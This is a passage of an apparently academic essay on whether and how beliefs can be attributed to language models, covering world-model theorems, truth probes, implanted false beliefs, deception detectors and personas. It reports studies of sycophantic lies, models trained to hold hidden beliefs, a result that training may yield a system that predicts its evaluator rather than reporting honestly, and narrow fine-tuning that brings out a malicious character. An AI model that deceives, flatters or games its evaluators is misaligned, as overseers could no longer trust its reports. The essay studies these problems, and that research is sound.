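*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of these assumptions. The agent may choose at random, may see only part of its environment, and needs to do well only on average over a set of tests. In each test, it bets on whether some event will follow a series of actions. Even bets show only whether the agent should consider the event more or less likely than not. To estimate the probability itself, we can have the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known chances, as we did to measure the traveller's credence. With ten evenly spaced chances, Nayebi's bound implies a typical error of at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one that falls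 1% short of the best possible on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows for random choices and hidden states, and requires competence at far fewer goals than the theorem by Richens and colleagues does.

The world model in these theorems is information that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that their result doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. The extraction procedure also recovers how the environment actually works, and we can treat this as what the agent believes only if we assume something about how its beliefs guide its behaviour. If we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

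### Why both sets of results are true

The theorems differ in what the observer gets to see.

| Source | Where the agent must do well | What the observer can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bellot and colleagues | In the training environment, or a few environments | A range for how much better one option seems to the agent after a change |
| Richens and Everitt | After every local intervention | The causes of everything that affects the outcome |
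| Richens and colleagues | On many multi-step goals in one environment | The probability of each result of each action |
| Nayebi | On average, over a set of bets | The probabilities of the events in the bets, if the odds vary |

In the medical example, Richens and Everitt's observer would have watched the system choose a treatment with everyone's blood pressure fixed. Bellot and colleagues' observer is trying to predict that choice. If the system chose treatment 1, it could not have model B.

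The theorems about capable agents don't justify predictions about untested situations. They apply only if the agent is competent in all the situations they cover, and good results in some don't guarantee good results in the rest. If we just assumed that the system would choose well with blood pressure fixed, our prediction would rest on our own knowledge of which treatment is better, and the system's past behaviour would add little.

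A system that can achieve one kind of goal may fail at it in a new environment. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together. A robot can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the lamp turns on the heater or the heater turns on the lamp. But if someone removes the lamp's bulb, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the heater will still come on. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new tasks.

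Real agents are also good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies an agent's world model one piece at a time, using goals that depend on a single step. In a simulated maze with 625 positions, the researchers put a key and a door at certified steps, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at steps that failed certification, the agent often went round in circles. The method requires the true probability of each step, or a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues also prove that, for goals an agent does badly at, one can always construct a false world model under which the same behaviour looks competent. The agent's failures could therefore come from false beliefs or from bad planning.

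Success at one task can mislead observers about what a system has learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a neural network trained on planetary orbits that accurately predicted orbits in solar systems outside its training data. When the researchers used the network to predict forces, its predictions followed a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that this failure persisted with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data. An observer who had seen only the orbit predictions could reasonably have concluded that the network had learned Newton's law of gravity.

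### Which behaviour to record

The calculation that puts treatment 1's advantage between −0.4 and 0.8 already assumes unlimited data, so more records from the same situation can't narrow the range. Watching the system choose with blood pressure fixed would settle the matter if the system believed the drug worked.

Testing only part of a planned change can also help. Suppose a hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, but only 30% of the patients in the training data already had healthy blood pressure and the right diet. That is too few for an observer to rule out either treatment. If 70% of patients have healthy blood pressure in a trial that fixes only diet, the observer may be able to rule one out. Bellot and colleagues' second theorem gives the exact condition for combining such trials, provided that the system's beliefs are right in each of them.

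A developer can't test every change in situation, so it makes sense to start with changes that are likely to occur in use and where the possible choices include a dangerous one. The developer should describe each change specifically, because a vague description doesn't rule out any choice. Testing the system with bets at several odds and goals that take several steps will reveal more than repeatedly giving it the same two options.

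### Beliefs about what would have happened

Such tests still leave some causal beliefs undetermined. In training, 40% of patients recovered with treatment 0 and 40% failed to recover with treatment 1. Nobody sees how the same patient would do under each treatment, so the people who would recover with treatment 0 could be the same people who would not recover with treatment 1, or entirely different people. The system may therefore believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms 40% of patients, or that it harms nobody. Behaviour can still limit what the system believes about harm. If 95% of patients recover with treatment 1, the system can't believe that the choice harms more than 5%. Bellot and colleagues prove a theorem that gives such limits, so the claim in their introduction that behaviour alone cannot reveal a system's view of harm is too strong.

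The limits are useless for judging whether a system believes its decision is fair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to someone if its expected outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. Suppose a bank's system approves loans for one group and 70% of the borrowers repay. The system may believe that all of them would have repaid had they belonged to the other group, or that none would. The difference it believes group membership makes could therefore be anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. This range always includes zero and is always 100 points wide, so an observer can never establish that the system believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is close to fair.

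Testing the system under more interventions doesn't solve this problem in general. Nayebi proves that an agent can choose optimally in every test without revealing what it thinks would have happened in the same case after a different action. A researcher would have to ask the system or look inside it to find out.

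## What can evidence from inside the network add?

A language model's activations are hard to interpret. One small Llama model represents each token by 4,096 numbers at every layer, and none of them has a label such as "the model takes this to be true". Most attempts to find activations with that meaning use probes.

### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. We write a thousand statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and label each true or false. We feed them to the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the final full stop, where they can reflect the whole sentence. We then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone, and test it on statements that weren't used in training.

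Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a common kind called a linear probe. Let *h* be the list of activations for a statement, *μ* the average list for the training statements and *w* the weights that the probe learns. The statement's score is

*s* = *w* · (*h* − *μ*),

which means multiplying each activation's distance from the average by its weight and adding up the results. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. If there were only two activations, we could plot each statement as a dot, and *w* would be an arrow pointing from the false statements towards the true ones. Researchers therefore call *w* a truth direction.

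Researchers often measure a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

### Four criteria for a belief

A high AUROC shows that the activations carry information that correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating a representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

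- Accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the readings are mostly right. If they weren't, they couldn't help explain why the model does so well.
- Coherence: the readings fit together. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, its negation reads as false, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works for cities, numbers and job applicants.
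- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

We can test accuracy only on settled questions, which rules out claims like "humans have free will." We can test coherence on unsettled questions too. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not take it to be both even and odd. Uniformity matters mainly for practical reasons, since it would let us read a model's beliefs on questions we can't check ourselves.

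On a list of settled facts, the true statements tend to share many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that detected popular opinion would be accurate on such a list, and could also be fairly coherent and work for every subject. We could add popular misconceptions to the list, but if the probe classified one as true, the model might share the misconception. This is why the fourth criterion is important.

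### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. A method by Collin Burns and colleagues, which looked for coherent readings instead of using labels, was also fragile.

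In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that sufficiently large models represent truth along a direction. But the direction they found for positive statements about cities seemed to differ from the one for negative statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth affects the activations along two directions. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, truth contributes

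*t***g** + *tn***p**

to the activations, where **g** is a general truth direction and **p** is one that reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe that trains only on affirmative statements can't tell the two apart, so it learns **g** + **p**. If the directions are at right angles, the probe separates true from false affirmative statements by an amount proportional to |**g**|² + |**p**|², but negated ones by only |**g**|² − |**p**|². If **p** is the stronger of the two, the second amount is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds of statement allows a probe to find **g**, and the resulting classifier was right about 94% of simple statements.

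Poulis and colleagues then followed the two directions through all 32 layers of a Llama model. At layer 7, **p** accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and **g** for about 10%. A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore rank negated ones backwards, and in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on them was close to 0. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about a third. In the middle layers **g** became dominant, and the same probe worked on both kinds of statement. The two directions therefore seem to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed format for storing truth.

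### Where the results stand in 2026

Negation is no longer the main obstacle for probes, but they fail in other ways. One of Poulis and colleagues' harder statements was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on similar statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations for the longer lists therefore contained the information, but along a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about one city also produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the original. All four models tested were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may represent truth more uniformly.

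In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them.

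Ying and colleagues conclude that some truth directions are general and others specific, and that a probe trained on one kind of example finds a mixture of the two. This makes uniformity harder to rely on, because a direction that works for every kind of statement in the training set may not work for a new kind. Ying and colleagues also warn that new types of deception may escape even a broadly trained detector.

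Other probes detect something that usually accompanies truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples that separate truth from the features that usually accompany it. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, so the answer "(13)" is correct but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" obeys it but is wrong. In another, earlier examples reward false answers, which makes a false answer the more likely continuation. A third gives the model a character who privately believes something false. All eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

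The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including correct answers that broke an instruction, and it passed all three. This is progress because a probe that passes can't just be detecting obedience or likely text. However, other properties that nobody has thought to test may also tend to accompany truth.

### Board positions and the choice of labels

The best evidence that a network represents a situation still comes from the Othello model described earlier, whose moves changed when researchers altered its internal representation of the board. But how well a probe reads the board depends on the labels. The original probes were non-linear and classified squares as black or white. Later researchers found that a linear probe could read the board if the labels were "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to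 move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a piece is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can't calculate this product if the network stores the two numbers along separate directions. A researcher who tried only "black" and "white" might wrongly conclude that the network had no simple representation of the board.

Friedman and Duede (2026) warn in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that "true" is our label for what a truth probe detects, and that "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" might fit the network's own categories better.

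The rules of Othello also make it easy to test whether the model uses its representation of the board. If we flip a square in that representation, the rules determine which moves become legal. We have no such rules for what a model should do if we change its belief about whether a bill will pass. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accurate beliefs help an honest model tell the truth and a dishonest one deceive, so the change we should expect in the output also depends on the model's goals.

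### Does the model use what the probe reads?

We can test whether a model uses a truth direction by changing its activations along that direction and observing the output. In a test by Marks and Tegmark, described by Herrmann and Levinstein, the researchers ask a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true, then push its activations towards "false". If this reliably makes the model less likely to answer "true", the model is using the direction, at least to answer that question. Since a belief should also guide other tasks, this result is only partial evidence of belief.

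Ying and colleagues ran a broader test on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much changing the activations shifted the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Most of the specific truth directions raised these odds, by about 5% on average, but the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Even the directions that helped mainly strengthened answers that the model was already more likely to give.

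These effects are small, and the questions covered only factual knowledge. But they show why a direction's accuracy and uniformity don't establish that the model uses it. The direction that best separated true from false across all kinds of statement was worse at steering the model than most of the specific ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that a probe can detect this combination even though the model never uses it.

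### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also try to create a belief, rather than search for one, and check whether it behaves like the model's other beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a Llama model believe 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They either stated the claim persuasively in the prompt, edited the model's weights, or trained the model on about 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true. Højmark and colleagues later trained models on invented documents to change their beliefs about graders.

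One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers tested whether the model applied the claim by asking it for code to run a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether it would stick to the claim by telling it that someone had just trained it on something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

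Direct editing worked badly throughout. Prompted models applied the claims widely but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on documents applied most claims and defended them, sometimes trying to persuade the other side. In a separate experiment with a reasoning model, thinking for longer made almost no difference. The absurd claims were more fragile. For example, a model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems could still identify it as the mistake in a passage it was asked to criticise.

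Ordinary truth probes did not distinguish the prompted models from the trained ones. In both, they usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. So we can't tell from a probe reading whether a model will defend a claim or drop it at the first objection. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines prompting with training. It trains a model on documents that match the facts listed in its prompt. The model holds these facts more firmly than an ordinary prompted model does, but still drops them when a user keeps pushing back.

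Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 true claims that the model already knew, and looked for a single direction that separated true from false across all 60. They trained the probe on 59 claims at a time and tested it on the one left out. It identified most of the false claims, but only two of the five invented events dated shortly before the model's original training data ended, and none of those dated after.

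They warn that just because the probe can tell an implanted claim apart doesn't mean the model disbelieves it. The probe partly responded to how hypothetical or unusual the text seemed, and the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### Believing or merely accepting

A defence lawyer may plan a trial on the basis that the client is innocent without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't tell whether a language model believes things or merely accepts them. Acceptance can guide what a system does, occur across all topics and be fairly coherent, so a representation could meet much the same criteria whether it reflects belief or acceptance.

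Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, from acceptance, which depends on what is at stake. A lawyer who assumes in court that a client is innocent would drop that assumption when deciding whether to lend them money. Friedman and Duede think that a probe trained on true and false sentences is far too crude to detect this difference, and that even designing a suitable dataset is an unsolved problem.

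They are right about existing probes. The prompted claims in Slocum and colleagues' experiment look very much like acceptance, since the models acted on them but abandoned them under pressure, yet ordinary probes classified them as true. But I don't think this shows that no probe could distinguish acceptance from belief, because we can vary evidence and stakes separately.

Suppose a coding agent has to decide whether to rely on a backup. The backup log has either no errors or several, and, independently, the files are either old shopping lists or the only copies of patients' records. Even when the log is clean, a careful agent will plan for the patients' records as if the backup might have failed. But its estimate of how likely the backup is to work should depend only on the log, not on what the files contain.

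We could train one probe to predict what the log records and another to predict whether the plan relies on the backup. If the stakes barely affect the first probe's readings but do affect the second's, the states they detect are candidates for belief and acceptance, respectively. We could then alter each state. Changing the belief should change the agent's estimate and, when enough is at stake, its plan, while changing the acceptance should change only the plan.

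The experiment might fail because small models may not keep belief and acceptance separate. As an earlier section reported, the probabilities they state can shift when payoffs appear in the prompt. The experiment's labels also come from how the agent behaves in different situations. This supports Friedman and Duede's view that interpretability needs behaviour, but not a general claim that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

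### No answer key for deception

Many researchers want to use probes to catch models that deceive people. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we can't yet tell whether such a detector works. To test one, we need definite examples of both deception and honesty, and labelling them requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

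A wrong answer may have several explanations. In one test, models had to answer a multiple-choice question about viruses with a single letter, and were told that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Google's Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, but often went on to say that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would hardly say this, so the wrong letter may not be the deliberate lie it looks like. Gemma may have wanted to refuse and found no way to do so in one letter.

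A prompt can also change what a model believes rather than make it lie. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the prompt changed which model Gemini believed it was, its claim to be Qwen was mistaken but honest.

Implanting a belief doesn't give us a known correct answer either, because we still have to verify that the model has adopted the belief, using the same imperfect methods as for any other belief. Smith and colleagues add that there may be nothing for a probe to find. In a system like Block's lookup table, the stored lies need not share any internal feature.

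Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made one of the most careful attempts to avoid the problem. He trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs, checked that the beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning, and showed that they carried over to new tasks. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). But the judge had an advantage, because the labels depended on beliefs that could be read in that reasoning.

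### Can we train a model to tell us?

If we can't read a model's beliefs reliably, we might train it to report them, including beliefs about matters we can't check. Researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee success.

Suppose we train a system to say whether code is correct, rewarding it when an engineer agrees. An honest system reports its own best guess. Another system, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, predicts what the engineer will say. If the engineer is right about every piece of code in training, both systems get full reward. Their answers differ only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot.

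According to the theorem, training may produce the simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training and they follow a learnable pattern, then under further conditions on the environment, every fully capable system is a simulator, because an honest one would lose marks wherever the evaluator was wrong.

The result depends on several assumptions:

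- The feedback depends on how the system behaves, not on what happens inside it.
- The training has no tendency to favour one fully capable system over another. In practice, training may favour simpler solutions, and reporting one's own view could be simpler than modelling an engineer.
- The system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This helps the developers, since a system with unfamiliar concepts would be even harder to question.
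- An honest answer is the system's single best guess. A system that is 51% confident and one that is 99% confident give the same answer, so honesty in this sense would not reveal credences.

The theorem therefore shows that the simulator is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't rule out using internal evidence in training, which Friedl and colleagues suggest exploring. But an ordinary truth probe would not solve the problem by itself. If it is trained only on code that the engineer judged correctly, the labels for "correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" are identical, so the probe could learn either.

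### What does a probe's score measure?

No experiment has established whether a probe's score of 0.73 can justifiably be read as a credence of 0.73. The following is reasoning from measurement theory, not a reported finding.

AUROC depends only on which statements score higher than others. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves it unchanged, so a high AUROC supports at most an ordinal scale, like Mohs hardness. Doubling all the weights in a probe leaves the ranking unchanged but turns an output of 0.73 into 0.88, and the size of the weights depends partly on how heavily the researcher penalises large ones in training. The researcher also chooses the zero point, because a score of zero means only that the activations are as far along the truth direction as the training average.

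Measuring credences, rather than only ranking them, requires a repeatable unit, like the copies of a unit rod used to measure length. Evidence might provide one. Suppose several independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time, report that a bill has passed. For an agent that updates correctly, each report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Starting from even odds, the credence rises to 0.8, then 0.94, then 0.98. These increases get smaller, but the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each time.

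Now suppose that a probe's score also goes up by the same amount, say 2, with each report, and that it is 3 for "this fair coin will land heads". A statement that scores 7 is then two reports above even odds, so its odds are 16 to 1 and its credence is 0.94. If we multiply every score by 10 and add 5, the increase per report becomes 20, the coin's score becomes 35 and the statement's score becomes 75. The statement is still (75 − 35)/20 = 2 reports above even odds, so its credence doesn't change. The score would be an interval scale, like temperature in °C, and the credence would have a definite value.

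We could also find an urn for which "the ball will be red" gets the same score as "the bill will pass". If 60 of its 100 balls are red, the model's credence that the bill will pass is 0.6. This method uses only the order of the scores, but it assumes that equal scores mean equal confidence for urns and bills. The failures of uniformity described above give us reason to doubt that assumption. Both methods also assume that the model believes what it reads about the witnesses or the urn, and that the probe isn't just responding to the numbers in the text.

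### Which ties could internal evidence break?

If a credence scale of this kind worked, it could help us choose between attributions that fit the same behaviour. The table lists several pairs of such attributions from earlier sections.

| Rival attributions | Could internal evidence decide? |
|---|---|
| Credence *p*, or Zynda's 9*p* + 1 with the decision rule changed to match | No. On a structural realist view, these describe the same state in different notation |
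| A low credence in the bill, or a credence of 0.6 and a strong dislike of losing | Yes, by comparing the reading for the bill with readings for known chances |
| A credence of 1/6 in a long shot, or a credence of 1/8 and extra weight on long shots | Yes, in the same way, if the readings are precise enough |
| Hoping that a distant colony is thriving, or hoping that it is poor | Perhaps, if the network represents the two outcomes and values them separately |
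| A robot's original reward, or the same reward with a potential added | Only if the network represents rewards separately from the long-run value of each state |

An intervention could distinguish the traders in London and New York, whose different currencies hid their different opinions about the bill. Both are indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 if the bill passes and one that pays £1 if it fails. Suppose we could set each trader's credence that the bill will pass to one half and leave everything else alone. The London trader already has that credence, so nothing would change. The New York trader cares about dollars, and £1 will be worth $1 if the bill passes and $4 if it fails. To that trader, the first ticket would now be worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 and the second 0.5 × $4 = $2, so the New York trader would no longer be indifferent.

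To do this, we would have to know that the state we were changing was a credence. If it is, changing it should also change what the trader expects to read in tomorrow's newspapers, even when no money is at stake.

The network might not contain such a state. To choose between tickets, a trader needs only the product of credence and value for each outcome, and these products have the same ratio for both traders. A network that had learned only the products would make the same choices, but it would have no separate credence for a researcher to read or change. A representationalist should then say that the network has no particular credence in the bill, however well either trader's psychology predicts its choices.

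## Is the believer the network, the conversation or the character?

Each of the two traders had one network and one history. A language model's network takes part in many conversations at once, and it can play different characters in them. Suppose it puts a bill's chance of passing at 60% in one conversation and 30% in another. The network has contradicted itself if it is the believer, but if each conversation has its own believer, then two believers disagree and both may be coherent.

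Every coherence test in the earlier sections assumes an answer to this question. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, calculated trading profits from probabilities stated in separate conversations. A trader can also profit by betting with two people who disagree, and this doesn't show that either is irrational. Mazeika and colleagues likewise fitted utilities to answers pooled from separate conversations.

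### Five candidates

| Candidate | What it is | Conflicting answers are a contradiction if they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, wherever they run | the same network |
| Virtual instance | One network running one conversation, on any hardware | the same network and conversation |
| Thread | The whole chain of computation behind one conversation, even if the network changes | the same conversation |
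| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one character is active | the same network, conversation and character |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a network that produce one character, in any conversation | the same network and character |

Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, cites another list of candidates, which also includes a model's lineage and the larger system of tools around it. Loi points out that recognising a familiar character does not tell us which of these we have met, just as recognising a guitarist's style in a solo does not tell us whether the guitarist or an imitator is playing.

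Chalmers favours the thread. He wants a candidate that processes the conversation, lasts throughout it, and is a single system, with apparent beliefs and desires that are coherent and match the ones it seems to have. The model fails because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and because its behaviour varies widely between conversations. A piece of hardware fails because successive replies may come from servers in different states, and each server handles many conversations. That leaves the virtual instance and the thread, which differ only when a company switches networks during a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons. Chalmers thinks the same interlocutor survives the switch, because the new network receives the conversation so far.

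Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, disagree. As a network processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it can look up later, and these contain information that the words don't. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line and steered the line towards that ending. A second network that took over after the first two words would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". The same network on a new server would rebuild almost the same stored results. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that replacing the network changes the mind, but that moving the same network to a new server need not.

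Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, expects that a text would still make sense if two networks took turns writing it one token at a time. If so, a coherent conversation is weak evidence that one believer lasted throughout it.

Goldstein and Lederman take an interpretationist approach. They look for the unit whose behaviour we can predict from a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman reject the model as the believer for much the same reason as Chalmers, and attribute attitudes to instances. On this view, an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals its prompt gives it.

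### Is it all role-play?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that the network has beliefs or goals. They describe it as a simulator that can play endlessly many characters, which only appear to have beliefs. Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object needn't pick one. It can give answers consistent with many objects and name one at the end. If we regenerate that last reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

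This is good evidence that the chatbot had no settled belief about "its" object. But the paper dates from May 2023 and focuses on networks with only pre-training. It also notes that the chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue, and many current models write out reasoning before they reply.

Developers now also put much more work into training one character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, keep the idea that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, but argue that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, we can understand talking to a chatbot as talking to that character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that four characters played by a Gemma model kept many of the internal features associated with the Assistant, while characters in stories the model wrote did not. A role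 the Assistant plays may therefore be less separate from it than a character it writes about.

None of this shows that the Assistant really has beliefs. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that the Assistant is a fictional character, and that realists can't explain how training would give a network the character's mental states. Predicting behaviour, though, depends on whether the character is stable, and networks' internals now provide some evidence about that.

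### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations linked to a character trait. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, then prompt it to suppress that trait, and subtract the second set of average activations from the first. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Such vectors help explain why training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. The training seems to move the whole network towards an "evil" character that it could already play.

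Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which three open models each played 275 roles, from librarian to demon. Between 4 and 19 directions in activation space, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important direction ran from roles like the Assistant to more fantastical ones. In a long conversation about its own experience, one model's activations drifted away from the Assistant end, and it began to describe itself as conscious. When the researchers prevented the drift, the model stopped describing itself that way.

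Beckmann and Butlin then edited only the stored results from the model's own earlier turns, moving them slightly back towards the Assistant. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the edited model called itself a language model all ten times. The words of the conversation were identical, so the stored results must have helped to maintain the character. This was a small experiment on one model.

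Some attitudes also seem to depend on the character. A direction that tracks how much a model likes a task responds strongly to creative writing when the model is the Assistant, and to writing a phishing email when it is an evil character. Belief may depend on the character too, since other researchers found that a direction separating true from false statements also changed with the character. But when models merely played historical figures, their representations of truth stayed largely intact, so there is probably no second believer with Darwin's opinions when a model answers as Charles Darwin.

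These findings led Beckmann and Butlin to add the last two candidates in the table. An instance-persona has more consistent values than a conversation in which the character changes. But the new character can still use everything stored under the old one, which makes the change look more like one individual changing personality. A model-persona can hold contradictory beliefs if two users tell it different things, and no memories connect its conversations. This candidate also requires characters to have natural boundaries, and the evidence for those is still partial. Beckmann and Butlin regard the virtual instance and both kinds of persona as serious candidates and do not choose among them.

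### Splitting a run of reasoning

Smolin and Wilder measured how much one network's stated probabilities vary between instances. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases in each of three domains. For each case, the model reasoned about the question five separate times, without having to settle on a number. They then copied each piece of reasoning five times and had the model state a probability from each copy, which gave 750 answers (30 × 5 × 5) per model and domain.

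The reasoning a copy inherited typically explained about half of the variation among answers to the same case. At exactly half, the typical gap between two answers is about 1.4 times (√2) as large when they follow different reasoning as when they follow the same reasoning. If the reasoning made no difference, the two gaps would be equal.

In a second experiment, the models reasoned about each case 20 times, then answered all 16 of the prompts described earlier from copies of each piece of reasoning. Probability reports and decisions predicted each other to some extent even when they came from different pieces of reasoning, but they usually did so better, sometimes much better, when they came from the same piece.

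So an observer who has seen this instance's answers has useful information that an observer who knows only which network is answering lacks. This may also explain part of the mismatch between probabilities and decisions in the clinical tests, since a model may have reasoned about each separately and reached different conclusions.

The experiment does not show that each instance is a separate believer. A person who thought about the same case on two occasions might also reach different conclusions, and we would say that one person had been of two minds. The researchers also did not vary the character or the network. If a different network continued the same reasoning and gave similar answers, the answers would depend mostly on the text, and attributing beliefs to the thread would predict them as well as attributing beliefs to the instance. Smolin and Wilder say they have made the question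 precise but have not settled it.

### How two consistent characters can look like one confused agent

Suppose a coding agent's network plays one of two characters. The careful one prefers writing tests to fixing a bug, and fixing a bug to writing documentation. The hasty one has the opposite ranking. Each always follows its ranking, and the careful one appears in 70% of conversations.

If we pool the conversations, the agent chooses tests over the bug 70% of the time, and it chooses the bug over documentation and tests over documentation at the same rate. These figures look like a single agent with a weak, noisy preference, but they don't fit the usual formula for such an agent. If every option had the same amount of noise, the first two figures would imply that the agent chooses tests over documentation 85% of the time.

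The result is worse if the question affects which character answers:

| Choice offered | Character that answers | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or bug | Careful | Tests |
| Bug or documentation | Careful | Bug |
| Tests or documentation | Hasty | Documentation |

The pooled preferences now go in a circle, although neither character's do.

Copying a conversation partway through could reveal the two characters. Suppose the character is fixed early in each conversation, and we then make two copies and ask each a different question, with neither copy seeing the other's answer. If the question doesn't affect which character answers, both answers will be careful in 70% of cases and both hasty in 30%. A single careful agent that makes random mistakes in 30% of its choices would give two careful answers in 49% of cases, two hasty ones in 9%, and one of each in 42%.

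This suggests that, before testing for coherence, researchers should state whether they expect the network, the conversation or the character to be coherent, and should prefer whichever best predicts answers they haven't yet seen.

### Can dividing the system rescue any attribution?

One objection is that a defender could explain away any contradiction by attributing the conflicting answers to different believers. If each answer could have its own believer, whose beliefs lasted only long enough to give it, no set of answers would count as incoherent.

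We can prevent this by counting the bits needed to describe each extra believer, as we did earlier when measuring whether attributing beliefs shortened a description of an agent's choices. Suppose we have 100 conversations with ten choices each, now between pairs drawn from 15 tasks. A ranking of 15 tasks takes about 40 bits to write down. The two characters again have opposite rankings and a 70:30 split.

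| Attribution | Bits for rankings | Bits for what the rankings leave open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
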